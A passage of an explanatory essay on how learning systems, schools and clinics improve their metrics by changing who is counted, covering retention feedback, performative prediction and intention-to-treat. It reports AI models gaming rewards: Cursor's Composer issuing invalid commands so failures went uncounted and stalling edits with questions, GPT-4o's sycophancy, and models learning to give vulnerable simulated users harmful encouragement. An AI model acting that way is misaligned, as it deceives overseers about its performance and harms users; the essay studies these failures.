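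A gap that always grows can still level off. In the dictation app, B speakers don't disappear as long as new ones keep signing up, though in the long run about 400 of the remaining 460 have only just joined. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate 1,000 users split almost evenly between two groups, one with a 50% chance of getting a recommendation and the other with a 40% chance. Users who get none leave, and the newcomers who replace them tend to resemble the people already there. The less interested group, which has the 40% chance, shrinks to a small fraction of the users.

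### Equal groups can drift apart

The problem can arise even when groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a system that at first served two groups of 1,000 users about equally well. Chance differences left slightly fewer users in one group, and retraining then favoured the larger group. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

The paper also gives a simpler example that shows why small differences can grow. One group's ideal setting is −1 and the other's is 1. Error is again the squared distance from the ideal, and the share of users who stay each round is e^(−error). When the groups are the same size, the best setting is 0, so everyone has an error of 1 and about 37% of users stay.

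Suppose one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other is 1% below. The setting moves by 0.01 towards the larger group, whose error falls to about 0.98. Its retention rises by about 2%, so it keeps about 3% more users than it would at balance. These users make up only 37% of the group in the next round, and the rest are newcomers, so the group is then about 1.1% above balance and the gap has grown by a tenth. If retention were less sensitive to error, newcomers would shrink the gap faster than departures widened it, and the groups would return to balance.

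### Limiting the worst error

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the system for the worst case instead of the average. Their method, *distributionally robust optimization*, gives some users more weight than others and minimizes the average error under whichever weighting makes it highest. Engineers choose how far the weights may vary. If the weights can vary enough to put all the weight on any group that makes up at least 20% of users, the worst-case error is at least as high as the average error of every such group. Keeping the worst-case error low therefore keeps each group's average error low, even if nobody knows which users belong to which group.

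In practice, training ignores errors below a cutoff and squares the excess above it, so an error 0.2 above the cutoff counts four times as much as one 0.1 above it.

In the dictation app, the lowest possible error for the worse-served group is 0.25, at a setting of 0.5. Both groups then have the same retention, so B's share stays at 40%. B has about 1,230 users instead of 460, but the app has about 3,100 users in total instead of 6,200, because A speakers leave much faster. A company that wanted the most users would choose the setting that drives B speakers away.

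Conflicts between groups of users may be milder in real systems. Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on software that suggests the next word in a tweet. Using 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, they trained some versions for average performance and others for worst-case performance. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, then rated the software and said whether they would keep using it. For African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell only slightly for Standard American English.

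The workers copied tweets assigned by researchers and might not have spoken the dialect. They also reported what they would do, and the researchers used those answers to simulate later rounds. The experiment is good evidence that the method can improve service for a minority, but weaker evidence that it would keep them as users.

*Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) notes that later researchers have applied the method to recommenders. Its main weakness is still that a high error doesn't always indicate a neglected group. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that the "least advantaged" users may mostly be cases the system happened to get wrong, and that the method can be very sensitive to outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that someone could deliberately create bad data that looked like a minority, and advised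 against using their method for decisions such as loans or admissions.

### When niche users disappear

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) works out when a minority of users disappears altogether. Its model has mainstream users, who like popular items, and niche users, who like the others. The recommender guesses each visitor's class from their profile, a list of numbers describing them. A correct guess makes people in that class a little more likely to visit in future, and a wrong guess makes them less likely. The recommender learns much faster than users change their habits, so it always has the best fit to the current mix of visitors.

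Niche users visit more often as long as the recommender guesses correctly for more than half of them. They can therefore get worse service than mainstream users and still stay. They drift away only if the recommender does worse than a coin toss for them. When the average profiles of the two classes overlap, this happens if mainstream users make up more than a threshold share of the population:

p* = nS / (nS + mO)

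Here m and n are the rates at which mainstream and niche users currently visit. S measures the strength of the average niche profile, and O measures how much it overlaps with the average mainstream profile. S and O both depend on how varied the users are and on the current mix of visitors.

If O is half of S and both classes visit equally often, the threshold is 67%. If niche users then visit half as often while S and O stay the same, the threshold falls to 50%. A mainstream share of 60% would therefore be safe only in the first case. The niche class disappears completely only if the threshold also doesn't rise again as its visits decline.

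Users can begin to visit more often and still leave later. In one simulation, the classes were equal in size and the threshold was 53%. Both classes began to visit more often, but mainstream visits grew faster, which lowered the threshold to 49%, and the niche users eventually disappeared. The class that survives doesn't have to be a majority. In the main simulation, the threshold was only 35%, and niche users vanished even though they were half the population. Both classes stayed when the mainstream share was 25%.

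If the two classes' average profiles point in opposite directions at every possible mix of visitors, the recommender can easily tell the classes apart, and both stay whatever their relative size. If the profiles overlap, both classes can still stay when the mainstream share is within a certain range and the spread of profiles meets several conditions. Above that range niche users leave, and below it mainstream users do. The two classes can't both disappear, because the best-fitting recommender can't do worse than a coin toss for both.

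Because this model has no separate stream of newcomers, a class can vanish instead of settling at a small share as the B speakers do.

### Departures from a music service

Shashidhar and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon Music, also studied about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service they don't name. They classed listeners as niche if at least 70% of their interactions were with niche items, and as mainstream if at least 70% were with popular ones. They counted anyone who went 30 days without an interaction as having left. Close to half of the niche listeners left, compared with about a quarter of the mainstream ones.

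Listeners who left also tended to click on recommendations further down their lists. This suggests that the service had ranked the music they wanted too low, but it doesn't show that this is why they left. Niche listeners may differ in other ways. For example, someone who plays only a few songs can easily pass the 70% mark by chance, and is also more likely to go a month without playing anything.

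However, some users with niche tastes are very active. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) found more of these users than expected by chance in datasets of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. Data from these users improved recommendations for mainstream users too, so losing them would probably make a service worse for everyone.

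For their simulation, Shashidhar and colleagues built profiles from the music data, divided users into two classes at a 50% cutoff, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class. The fitted distributions met the model's conditions for niche users to disappear, and the niche users did disappear in a run of 100,000 steps. The model assumes that bad recommendations drive people away, so running it can't test that assumption. The paper therefore overstates the result in calling it "concrete evidence" that the model captures bias in real recommenders. The simulation does show that the two classes on this service are unequal and similar enough for the niche class to vanish if the assumption is right. In the logs, niche users leave at a higher rate but don't disappear.

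A stronger test would give randomly chosen niche listeners better recommendations and measure how many more of them stayed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that Netflix ran on 8.5 million subscribers, comparing a frozen version of its recommender with one that engineers kept improving for 60 days. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. Better recommendations seem to make people use a service slightly more, but the paper does not report cancellations. Most of the shift in viewing was towards moderately popular titles, with almost no change for the least popular half of the catalogue.

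### Equal error and other reasons to leave

Shashidhar and colleagues suggest making the error rate equal for both classes and report that this works in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues had already explained why it should. If error determines retention, groups with equal error have equal retention, so each group's share of users matches its share of newcomers. They also simulated using the same cutoff for both groups, equalizing false positives, and equalizing the share of people who get a positive decision, which are three other common fairness rules. Under all three, one group came to dominate, sometimes even when the other had more newcomers.

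Equalizing error rates across groups doesn't keep the groups in proportion if people leave for reasons other than errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that loan applicants may leave because a lender rejects them, whether or not the decision was correct. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, 60 of whom would repay, and makes ten mistakes in each group. In the first group, all ten mistakes are loans to people who won't repay, so 70 people get loans. In the second, all ten are refusals of people who would have repaid, so 50 get loans. If rejected applicants never return, the bank loses 30 people from the first group and 50 from the second, despite equal error rates. To keep the groups in proportion, it would have to reject applicants from both at the same rate.

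People may also stay despite poor treatment. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of an online platform, found that minority drivers were more likely than others to keep using it. Perhaps they had fewer alternatives. When a badly served group stays, it keeps its weight in the average, so the feedback doesn't start. But the group's high retention is a poor measure of how well the service treats its members.

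Even when error does drive people away, a system can achieve equal error by serving everyone badly. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, note that if every group shrank to nothing at the same rate, a measure of disparity between groups would show no problem. They choose each version of a model partly for its effect on who will still be using it later, aiming to keep everyone in every group. In their simulations, this did better than applying a fairness method separately at each step. To use this approach, a company would first have to estimate why its users leave.

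How much a departure matters also depends on where people go. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several competing services. Each service retrains on its own users, while groups move towards whichever service suits them better. In the outcomes that last, each group uses a single service, and people get better predictions overall than they would if there were only one service. *Fairness for niche users and providers* (2025) similarly reports that niche users do better when they can switch to a recommender designed for them. The B speakers who abandon the dictation app may be better off if a rival caters to their accent, but otherwise they must choose between a bad app and none.

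## When a learning system gains by choosing its users

The dictation app's average error falls as B speakers leave, but its training never favours a setting because that setting drives people away.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose owners judge it by how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can score better by predicting more accurately, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

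*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. A crash-prediction system trained in summer will encounter snowy roads in winter, but that shift is not auto-induced because the system didn't cause the snow. Some auto-induced shifts are welcome. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes the data it receives.

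A recommender can change who its users are. A news site that promotes inflammatory stories, for example, may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. A recommender can also change what the same people want, since seeing a false story makes people more likely to believe it and presumably more likely to click on similar ones. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the same users' tastes *concept shift* and a change in the mix of users *covariate shift*, which is what a membership incentive rewards.

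### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often conflate when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

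A recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some kinds of user are harder to predict than others. If engineers train it one click at a time, the incentive stays hidden, because driving someone away doesn't improve the score for the current click. An extra layer of training that compares scores over a longer period can reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender may not learn to drive users away, because learning which recommendations do so may be too hard, or some other method may raise the score more.

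*Population-based training* is one such extra layer. Engineers train several copies of a system side by side, and at regular intervals they replace the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. Each copy still learns from one click at a time. But a copy that has lost its unpredictable users will score well at the end of the interval, so engineers are more likely to duplicate it.

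Krueger and colleagues tested this on two small problems they call unit tests. In one, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

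In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its score by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, training must have rewarded it for making later rounds easier.

Ordinary training almost never revealed the incentive in either test. Population-based training often did, especially with many copies and short intervals. Q-learning, a standard method, also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without any extra layer, though only from starting conditions chosen to make this possible. The learner usually repeats its last move, so it tends to cooperate in rounds that follow cooperation, and those rounds give higher rewards. Training may therefore take the future into account even when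 the system is set to ignore it.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier moves on and a rival benefits. In the unit tests, this brought cooperation close to normal levels, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval.

### The simulated news site

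Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top slot, and the user clicks on something. The more a type of user likes the top article, the more often that type visits in future. Their interest in that type of article also grows. The researchers ran 20 recommenders side by side, with and without population-based training, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

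Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made nearly all the visits.

A more accurate recommender might change its audience more just because it shows people what they like, so it is more informative to compare recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with population-based training changed both the user base and users' interests more than the others did, but below 60% they changed both less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

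The researchers say they built the shift into the environment. Every recommender on the simulated site changes its audience, however it is trained, so the experiment tests only whether a training method can make the change larger. The result also depended on the ten user types being about equally common at the start, and on the mix of users changing faster than their tastes. A real news site may meet neither condition.

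Here, context swapping made little difference to the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. This is probably because the audiences grow apart, so the best recommendations for one copy of the site are wrong for another. That is a serious weakness in the remedy, because it would face the same problem on a real service.

### Learning and steering

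Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, offer a more general description of systems that affect their own data. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. They measure a model's error on the population that the model itself produces, and call this its *performative risk*:

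PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model, ℓ(z; θ) is its error on person z, and D(θ) is the population that results from using the model. Because both the error and the population depend on θ, changing the model can lower the risk either by reducing errors on a given set of people or by changing who is in the population.

In a later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) separate these effects. Suppose that the current population, D(φ), is the result of an older model φ, and write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on population D. Then:

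PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets is the new model's error on the current population, and lowering it is *learning*. The term in brackets is the change in error due to the change in population, and making it negative is *steering*.

In the dictation app, steering can outweigh a loss in learning. Suppose the company keeps its setting at 0.4 until the user base settles, with B speakers at 28% of users and an average error of 0.215. It then switches to a new setting and waits for the user base to settle again.

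| New setting | Error on current users | Error on the users it ends up with | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no change) | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.200 | 0.152 | −0.048 |
| 0 | 0.277 | 0.062 | −0.215 |

A setting of 0.28 fits the current users best. A setting of 0 is perfect for A speakers and useless for B speakers, so on average it serves the current users worse than before. Yet it ends up with by far the lowest error, because every B speaker who joins leaves within a month.

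Monthly retraining would stop at a setting of about 0.07, which is the best fit to the users the app then has. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, and prove that retraining reaches one if the error function is well behaved and the population doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model. A company that minimized performative risk directly would instead choose a setting of almost exactly 0. This would reduce the error only slightly, from 0.069 to 0.062, but it would make the app worse for B speakers than even the remaining users' data would justify, purely because fewer B speakers would then stay.

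A company at a stable point always finds its data consistent with its model, even if a different model would do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. The proof that retraining reaches a stable model also assumes that the company observes everyone's outcomes, but a bank usually learns only whether the people it lent to repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted cases alone may never reach a stable model.

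Steering is broader than a membership incentive, because the formula treats users who leave and users whose tastes change the same way. Steering also requires influence over users. As *Performative Power* (2022) explains, a firm with a strong hold over its population can steer people towards more predictable behaviour. A small service whose users hardly react to it has to rely on learning.

### Recommenders trained on long-term behaviour

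Some companies now train recommenders on what users do days or weeks later, which could reveal incentives that training on individual clicks hides. The recommender in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) ranks items by how many days of listening they are likely to lead to over the next 60 days. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system trained on whether people come back to the images they save. The system increased the number of active users by about 0.1% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a system trained on users' long-run relationships with video creators raised weekly retention on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, by 0.021%.

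Departures can affect training of this kind, but they usually lower the score. A person who stops listening adds no more days of listening, and a person who quits lowers retention. These goals are closer to the total objective than to the served average, so they mostly reward keeping people. They can still reward neglecting some users when groups want different things, as they would in the dictation app.

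Retention is also hard to train on directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) points out that return visits are infrequent, come late, and are only partly due to any one recommendation. Engineers therefore train on quicker signals that predict return visits. If the quick signal is an average over current visitors, such as clicks per visit, the system again has an incentive to change who visits.

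### Assistants trained on their users' ratings

Developers of chat assistants increasingly train on feedback from their users, alongside ratings from paid workers. People who have left can't give feedback, and most of those who remain don't bother. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who came for other things had less influence on the training.

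Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave them to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But someone who already likes the assistant may both give hearts and stay, so earning more hearts wouldn't necessarily keep more people. In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received them 28% more often. It also scored worse on helpfulness and safety, and heavy training on hearts could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

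OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it had liked it.

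OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Longer-term measures might not have helped much, because test users were also more likely to return to the sycophantic version daily, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, according to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), but people may also return for the flattery. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

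Users may dislike bluntness more than they like flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective one and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary assistant got an average satisfaction rating of 4.41, higher than both sycophantic ones, while the objective assistant got 3.76. Training on ratings like these would penalize an assistant for being objective, but wouldn't necessarily push it towards extreme flattery.

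The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that training on current users' ratings can make an assistant worse, but not that the assistant gained by changing who its users were. OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for the user base to change much, and the loudest complaints came from existing users. If the update had stayed for a year, people who disliked flattery might have left, and later ratings would have come increasingly from people who enjoyed it.

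Fortune (2026) reports that by early 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o daily, and that some of them were so attached to it that they protested when OpenAI retired it. The remaining users' ratings would have been a poor guide to what everyone else wanted. But OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, so there is no reason to think the model drove the others away.

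An assistant that can tell its users apart may have less to gain from losing any of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement, such as encouragement to take drugs. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the models learned to identify and encourage them while treating the rest properly. The models raised the average rating without changing who was counted in it, by giving a vulnerable minority harmful replies that those users rated highly.

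### Evidence from deployed systems

No published study has shown that a deployed system changes who uses it because its training rewards it for doing so. The closest known case involves tasks instead of people. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to its work. At first the engineers discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

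Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In both cases, without anyone having to intend it, the model behaved like a surgeon who refuses a difficult patient to protect her survival rate.

Cursor has also deliberately let a model choose what counts. Its Tab feature suggests code as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward, in which the model gains 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for making no suggestion. A suggestion is then worth making only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.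 If it had as many chances to make suggestions as before, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. They still benefited, because they had fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

It would be harder to show that a system had done something similar with people, because audiences change for many reasons. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that people's prompts to chat assistants change considerably over time, and treats this change as natural. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that the model alone rarely causes real shifts, and represents them as a mixture of the model's effects and outside causes.

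Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, encountered this problem in feedback on Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average, and they made up a growing share of the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell from the data whether the model's behaviour had changed, people had come to trust AI more, or a different mix of people was giving feedback.

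A company could get a clearer answer by repeating Krueger's comparison with real users. It would randomly assign new users to two recommenders with the same objective, one trained click by click and the other on results over several weeks, and keep their training data separate. If the longer-term recommender lost more of the hard-to-predict users at the same accuracy, its training had probably led it to act on the incentive to lose them.

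## Fixed cohorts and intention-to-treat

That experiment would work only if the company kept track of the users each recommender lost. Counting people who leave or never get in is also the most direct way to remove a membership incentive.

A *fixed cohort* is a list of people chosen before the optimizer acts and kept as the denominator whatever happens to them. In the example of the clinic with nine patients and one free place, the two applicants are P, who hardly needs treatment, and Q, who has far more to gain. A clinic that counts only its own patients prefers P. If a funder instead lists all eleven people in advance and judges the clinic by the share who survive, the clinic does better by choosing Q. Treating Q gives an expected 10.21 survivors, an average of 0.928, while treating P gives 9.73, an average of 0.885.

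For this list, the average and the total always rank outcomes the same way, because the average is the total divided by 11, and the clinic can't change the 11. Fixing the list also removes the total objective's reward for treating more people than the clinic can treat well. Doubling its patients by hurrying raised the clinic's own total, but lowers the average across all 18 people from 0.825 to 0.60.

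Under *intention-to-treat*, researchers compare groups by counting each person in the group that person was first assigned to, even if the person switches treatment, stops or never starts. Suppose a trial assigns 100 heart patients to surgery and 100 to drugs, and 20 people die in each group. Ten of the deaths in the surgery group occur before the operation. If the researchers count only the people who had surgery, 10 out of 90 died, or 11%, and surgery looks much safer than drugs, at 20%. If they move the other ten to the drug group, because those patients only ever took drugs, the comparison becomes 11% against 27%. Keeping everyone in their original group gives 20% for both.

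A fixed cohort specifies in advance whose outcomes will be averaged, and intention-to-treat also keeps each person in the group they were assigned to. A fixed cohort doesn't require a comparison group, so alone it can't show how the same people would have fared otherwise. In a randomized trial, the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the average benefit of being assigned to the treatment, which may be smaller than the benefit of taking it.

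### Patients who stop treatment

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines for drug trials. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), which US regulators issued as guidance in 2021, draws three requirements from intention-to-treat. The analysis should include everyone relevant to the question, it should keep them in the groups they were randomly assigned to, and researchers should keep measuring people who stop treatment.

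The addendum also asks researchers to define the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they design a trial. Suppose some people in a painkiller trial stop taking the drug because it makes them sick. The researchers could still use these people's later pain scores, which is the usual intention-to-treat approach. They could count stopping as a failure, or use only the scores from before people stopped. They could also estimate what the scores would have been if these people had kept taking the drug, though ICH doubts this is a useful question when the drug itself made them stop. Each choice gives a different estimand, and ICH leaves open whether intention-to-treat always gives the most useful one.

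Death is a harder case, because a dead patient has no pain score. ICH warns against judging a life-saving treatment only by the average score among survivors. A drug that kept very ill people alive could worsen that average. One solution is to give patients who die a score that reflects their death, so they stay in the calculation.

Intention-to-treat is usually cautious, because people who stop taking a useful drug make it look less effective. But some trials aim to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If many people in both groups stop taking their drugs, the groups will look more alike even if the new drug is worse. A company running such a trial therefore has less reason to make sure patients keep taking their drugs.

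### Counting the whole entering class

North Carolina reported a high-school graduation rate of 97% for 2002–03, the highest in the US. Hall (2005), in *Getting Honest About Grad Rates*, explains that this was the share of graduates who had finished within four years, so it left out everyone who had dropped out. If half the students had dropped out and the other half had graduated on time, the state would have reported 100%. New Mexico's rate of 89% covered only students who had reached their final year.

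North Carolina's graduation rate was 68.3% when the state first calculated it for a whole entering class, in 2006, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *2017 Cohort Graduation Rate* (2017). Alaska's rate fell from 85% to 67% when the state began to count dropouts from all four years of high school. Federal regulations set a common national method in 2008.

That method uses an *adjusted* cohort. States start with everyone who enters ninth grade, the first year of high school, in a given year. They add students who transfer in and subtract those who die, emigrate or move to another school that awards diplomas. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *2025–26 Cohort Graduation Rate* (2026) gives a rate of 88.8%, or 112,662 graduates out of 126,816 students.

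The adjustments can still change the denominator. Among North Carolina students who entered in 2021, the graduation rate was 87.8% after four years and 88.9% after five. In the fifth year, the number of graduates rose by 1,199 and the cohort shrank by 231 students. With the four-year denominator, the five-year rate would have been 88.7%, so the adjustments made little difference here.

Recording dropouts as transfers can greatly raise a single school's graduation rate. Suppose 100 students enter, 70 graduate, 20 drop out and 10 move to other schools. The rate excludes transfers, so it is 70 out of 90, or 78%. If the school records 10 of the dropouts as transfers, the rate becomes 70 out of 80, or 88%.

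WBEZ's *CPS lowers graduation rate after errors found* reports that 25 Chicago high schools had recorded at least 2,200 dropouts as transfers since 2011. The district revised its 2014 graduation rate down from 69.4% to 66.3%. According to Public Radio East (2015), the district's inspector general had found that staff were deliberately misrecording dropouts. Schools had listed large groups of students as "transferred to Mexico" without naming a school there, and one school recorded an average of more than 100 students a year as leaving for homeschooling.

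Mistakes and vague rules can have the same effect as cheating. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Calculating and Reporting Graduation Rates in California* (2018) found inadequate paperwork for 64 of 110 students whom three local bodies had removed from the 2013–14 cohort. California replied, reasonably, that missing paperwork doesn't prove the reason for removal was false. But the state had also broken federal rules by removing 10,543 students who left for adult education or community college, a quarter of all its removals, and had counted some students with alternative diplomas as graduates. Correcting both errors would have lowered its 81% graduation rate by about two percentage points. California officials said the federal guidance was vague. Alabama had less of an excuse, because it kept counting alternative diplomas after federal officials told it not to,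 according to the same office's *Calculating and Reporting Graduation Rates*.

A school can also lose weak students without falsifying anything. Education Next's *Is the High School Graduation Rate Really Going Up?* describes how alternative charter schools in Orange County, Florida, recruited students who were unlikely to graduate on time. Those students no longer counted towards their old schools' graduation rates, but they should still have counted in Florida's overall rate, which is a reason to check the state's figure alongside each school's.

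Even so, much of the national rise in graduation seems to be real. In *Is the Rise of High School Graduation Rates Real?*, Harris, Liu and colleagues (2020) found only a very slight increase in Louisiana's recorded departures of the kinds a state can't easily verify, such as moves to private schools, other states or homeschooling. Louisiana audits a sample of departures every year, which may have discouraged cheating. Brookings' *Are America's rising high school graduation rates real*, a summary of the research, adds that the share of all Americans aged 18 to 24 who had finished high school or an equivalent rose from about 85% to 93% between 2001 and 2016. A school can't raise that share by misrecording dropouts, because they still count as part of the age group.

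### Births per treatment started

In vitro fertilization (IVF) can fail at several stages. A woman usually takes drugs that make her produce eggs, then doctors retrieve the eggs, fertilize them, and transfer an embryo to her womb. A clinic that reports births per transfer leaves out everyone whose treatment ended before a transfer.

Suppose 100 women start treatment at a clinic, 70 reach a transfer and 28 give birth. The clinic's success rate is 40% per transfer but 28% per treatment started. If the clinic cancels the ten least promising transfers, which would have produced one birth, its rate per transfer rises to 45%. Its rate per treatment started falls to 27%, which correctly reflects the birth lost to the cancellations.

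US law requires clinics to report every treatment cycle they start, according to The Hospitalist. A clinic's success rates include cycles it abandons partway, according to the CDC's *Commonly Asked Questions*. The CDC also publishes rates for later stages, which help patients see where treatment tends to fail.

Clinics still have some control over which cycles count as starts. *Is meaningful reporting of national IVF outcome data possible?* (2010) warns that clinics and countries have different policies for reporting started cycles, and that some starts go unreported. It recommends counting births per 100 embryos transferred instead. That would stop clinics from gaining by hiding failed starts and remove the advantage of transferring several embryos at once, but it would again leave out women who never reach a transfer.

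A clinic can also remove a cycle from its figures by relabelling it. FertilityAuthority's *Success Rates Matter* (2014), a press release, describes a study of US data from 2005 to 2010 led by Vitaly Kushnir. The study found that the national fertility society's reports were excluding a growing number of started cycles, which made several clinics' results look better. Some figures in CDC's *2016 Fertility Clinic Report* also excluded *banking cycles*, in which a clinic freezes eggs or embryos for later. Many patients have good reasons to freeze embryos, but if banking cycles don't count, a clinic could use the label for patients who seem unlikely to succeed. CDC's *How to Interpret ART Success Rates* now gives a rate for all cycles in which the clinic planned to retrieve eggs, which should make relabelling less useful.

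None of these rates covers women whom a clinic refuses to treat. Spring Fertility, which runs fertility clinics, complains that the society's reporting method discourages clinics from treating women with few eggs left. The company has an interest in explaining away low success rates, but the arithmetic supports its complaint, because a clinic with a rate of 28% per start can raise that rate by refusing anyone whose chance is 5%.

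### Counting users who stop coming

Companies often judge a website by what its active users do, such as how many minutes they spend on it. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 people to an old design and 1,000 to a new one. With the old design, 800 people keep visiting and spend an average of 10 minutes a day on the site. With the new one, only 600 keep visiting, but they average 12 minutes. The new design raises time per active user by 20% but lowers time per assigned user from 8 minutes to 7.2, because the average over assigned users counts people who left as zeros.

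Counting every assigned user is a form of intention-to-treat. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), which draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, recommends it partly because a new feature can't change how many people were assigned to it, but can easily change other denominators, such as the number of page loads. When links on the MSN home page began to open in a new tab, the page appeared to load 8.3% more slowly. People no longer had to reload it by pressing the back button, so it loaded 7.8% fewer times, and the missing loads were mostly fast ones.

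Averaging over users doesn't help if each user's score is a ratio with a changing denominator. Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN page and measured how often each user clicked on it per time it appeared. The block appeared three times as often, so the average fell by 40% even though clicks rose by 74%.

A team that finds no improvement across all users can keep dividing them into smaller groups until one improves. With enough groups, some will improve by luck. A new feature can also move people between groups. In one test of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, visits per user rose both among people who saw extra links under a search result and among those who didn't, but did not change significantly across all users. The new version had moved some of the first group's less active people into the second, which is another case of the Will Rogers phenomenon.

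Data cleaning can remove people too. Microsoft lengthened a slideshow on MSN from 12 images to 16, and engagement seemed to fall. But a bot filter had excluded some real users because they clicked so much, and after engineers adjusted it, the results showed a big increase. Before the fix, the analysis included fewer users of the new version than random assignment should have produced, a warning sign that companies can check for in every experiment. A filter that happened to exclude unhappy users would instead hide a failure, much as Cursor's engineers did when they discarded their coding model's invalid commands.

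### Who gets on the list

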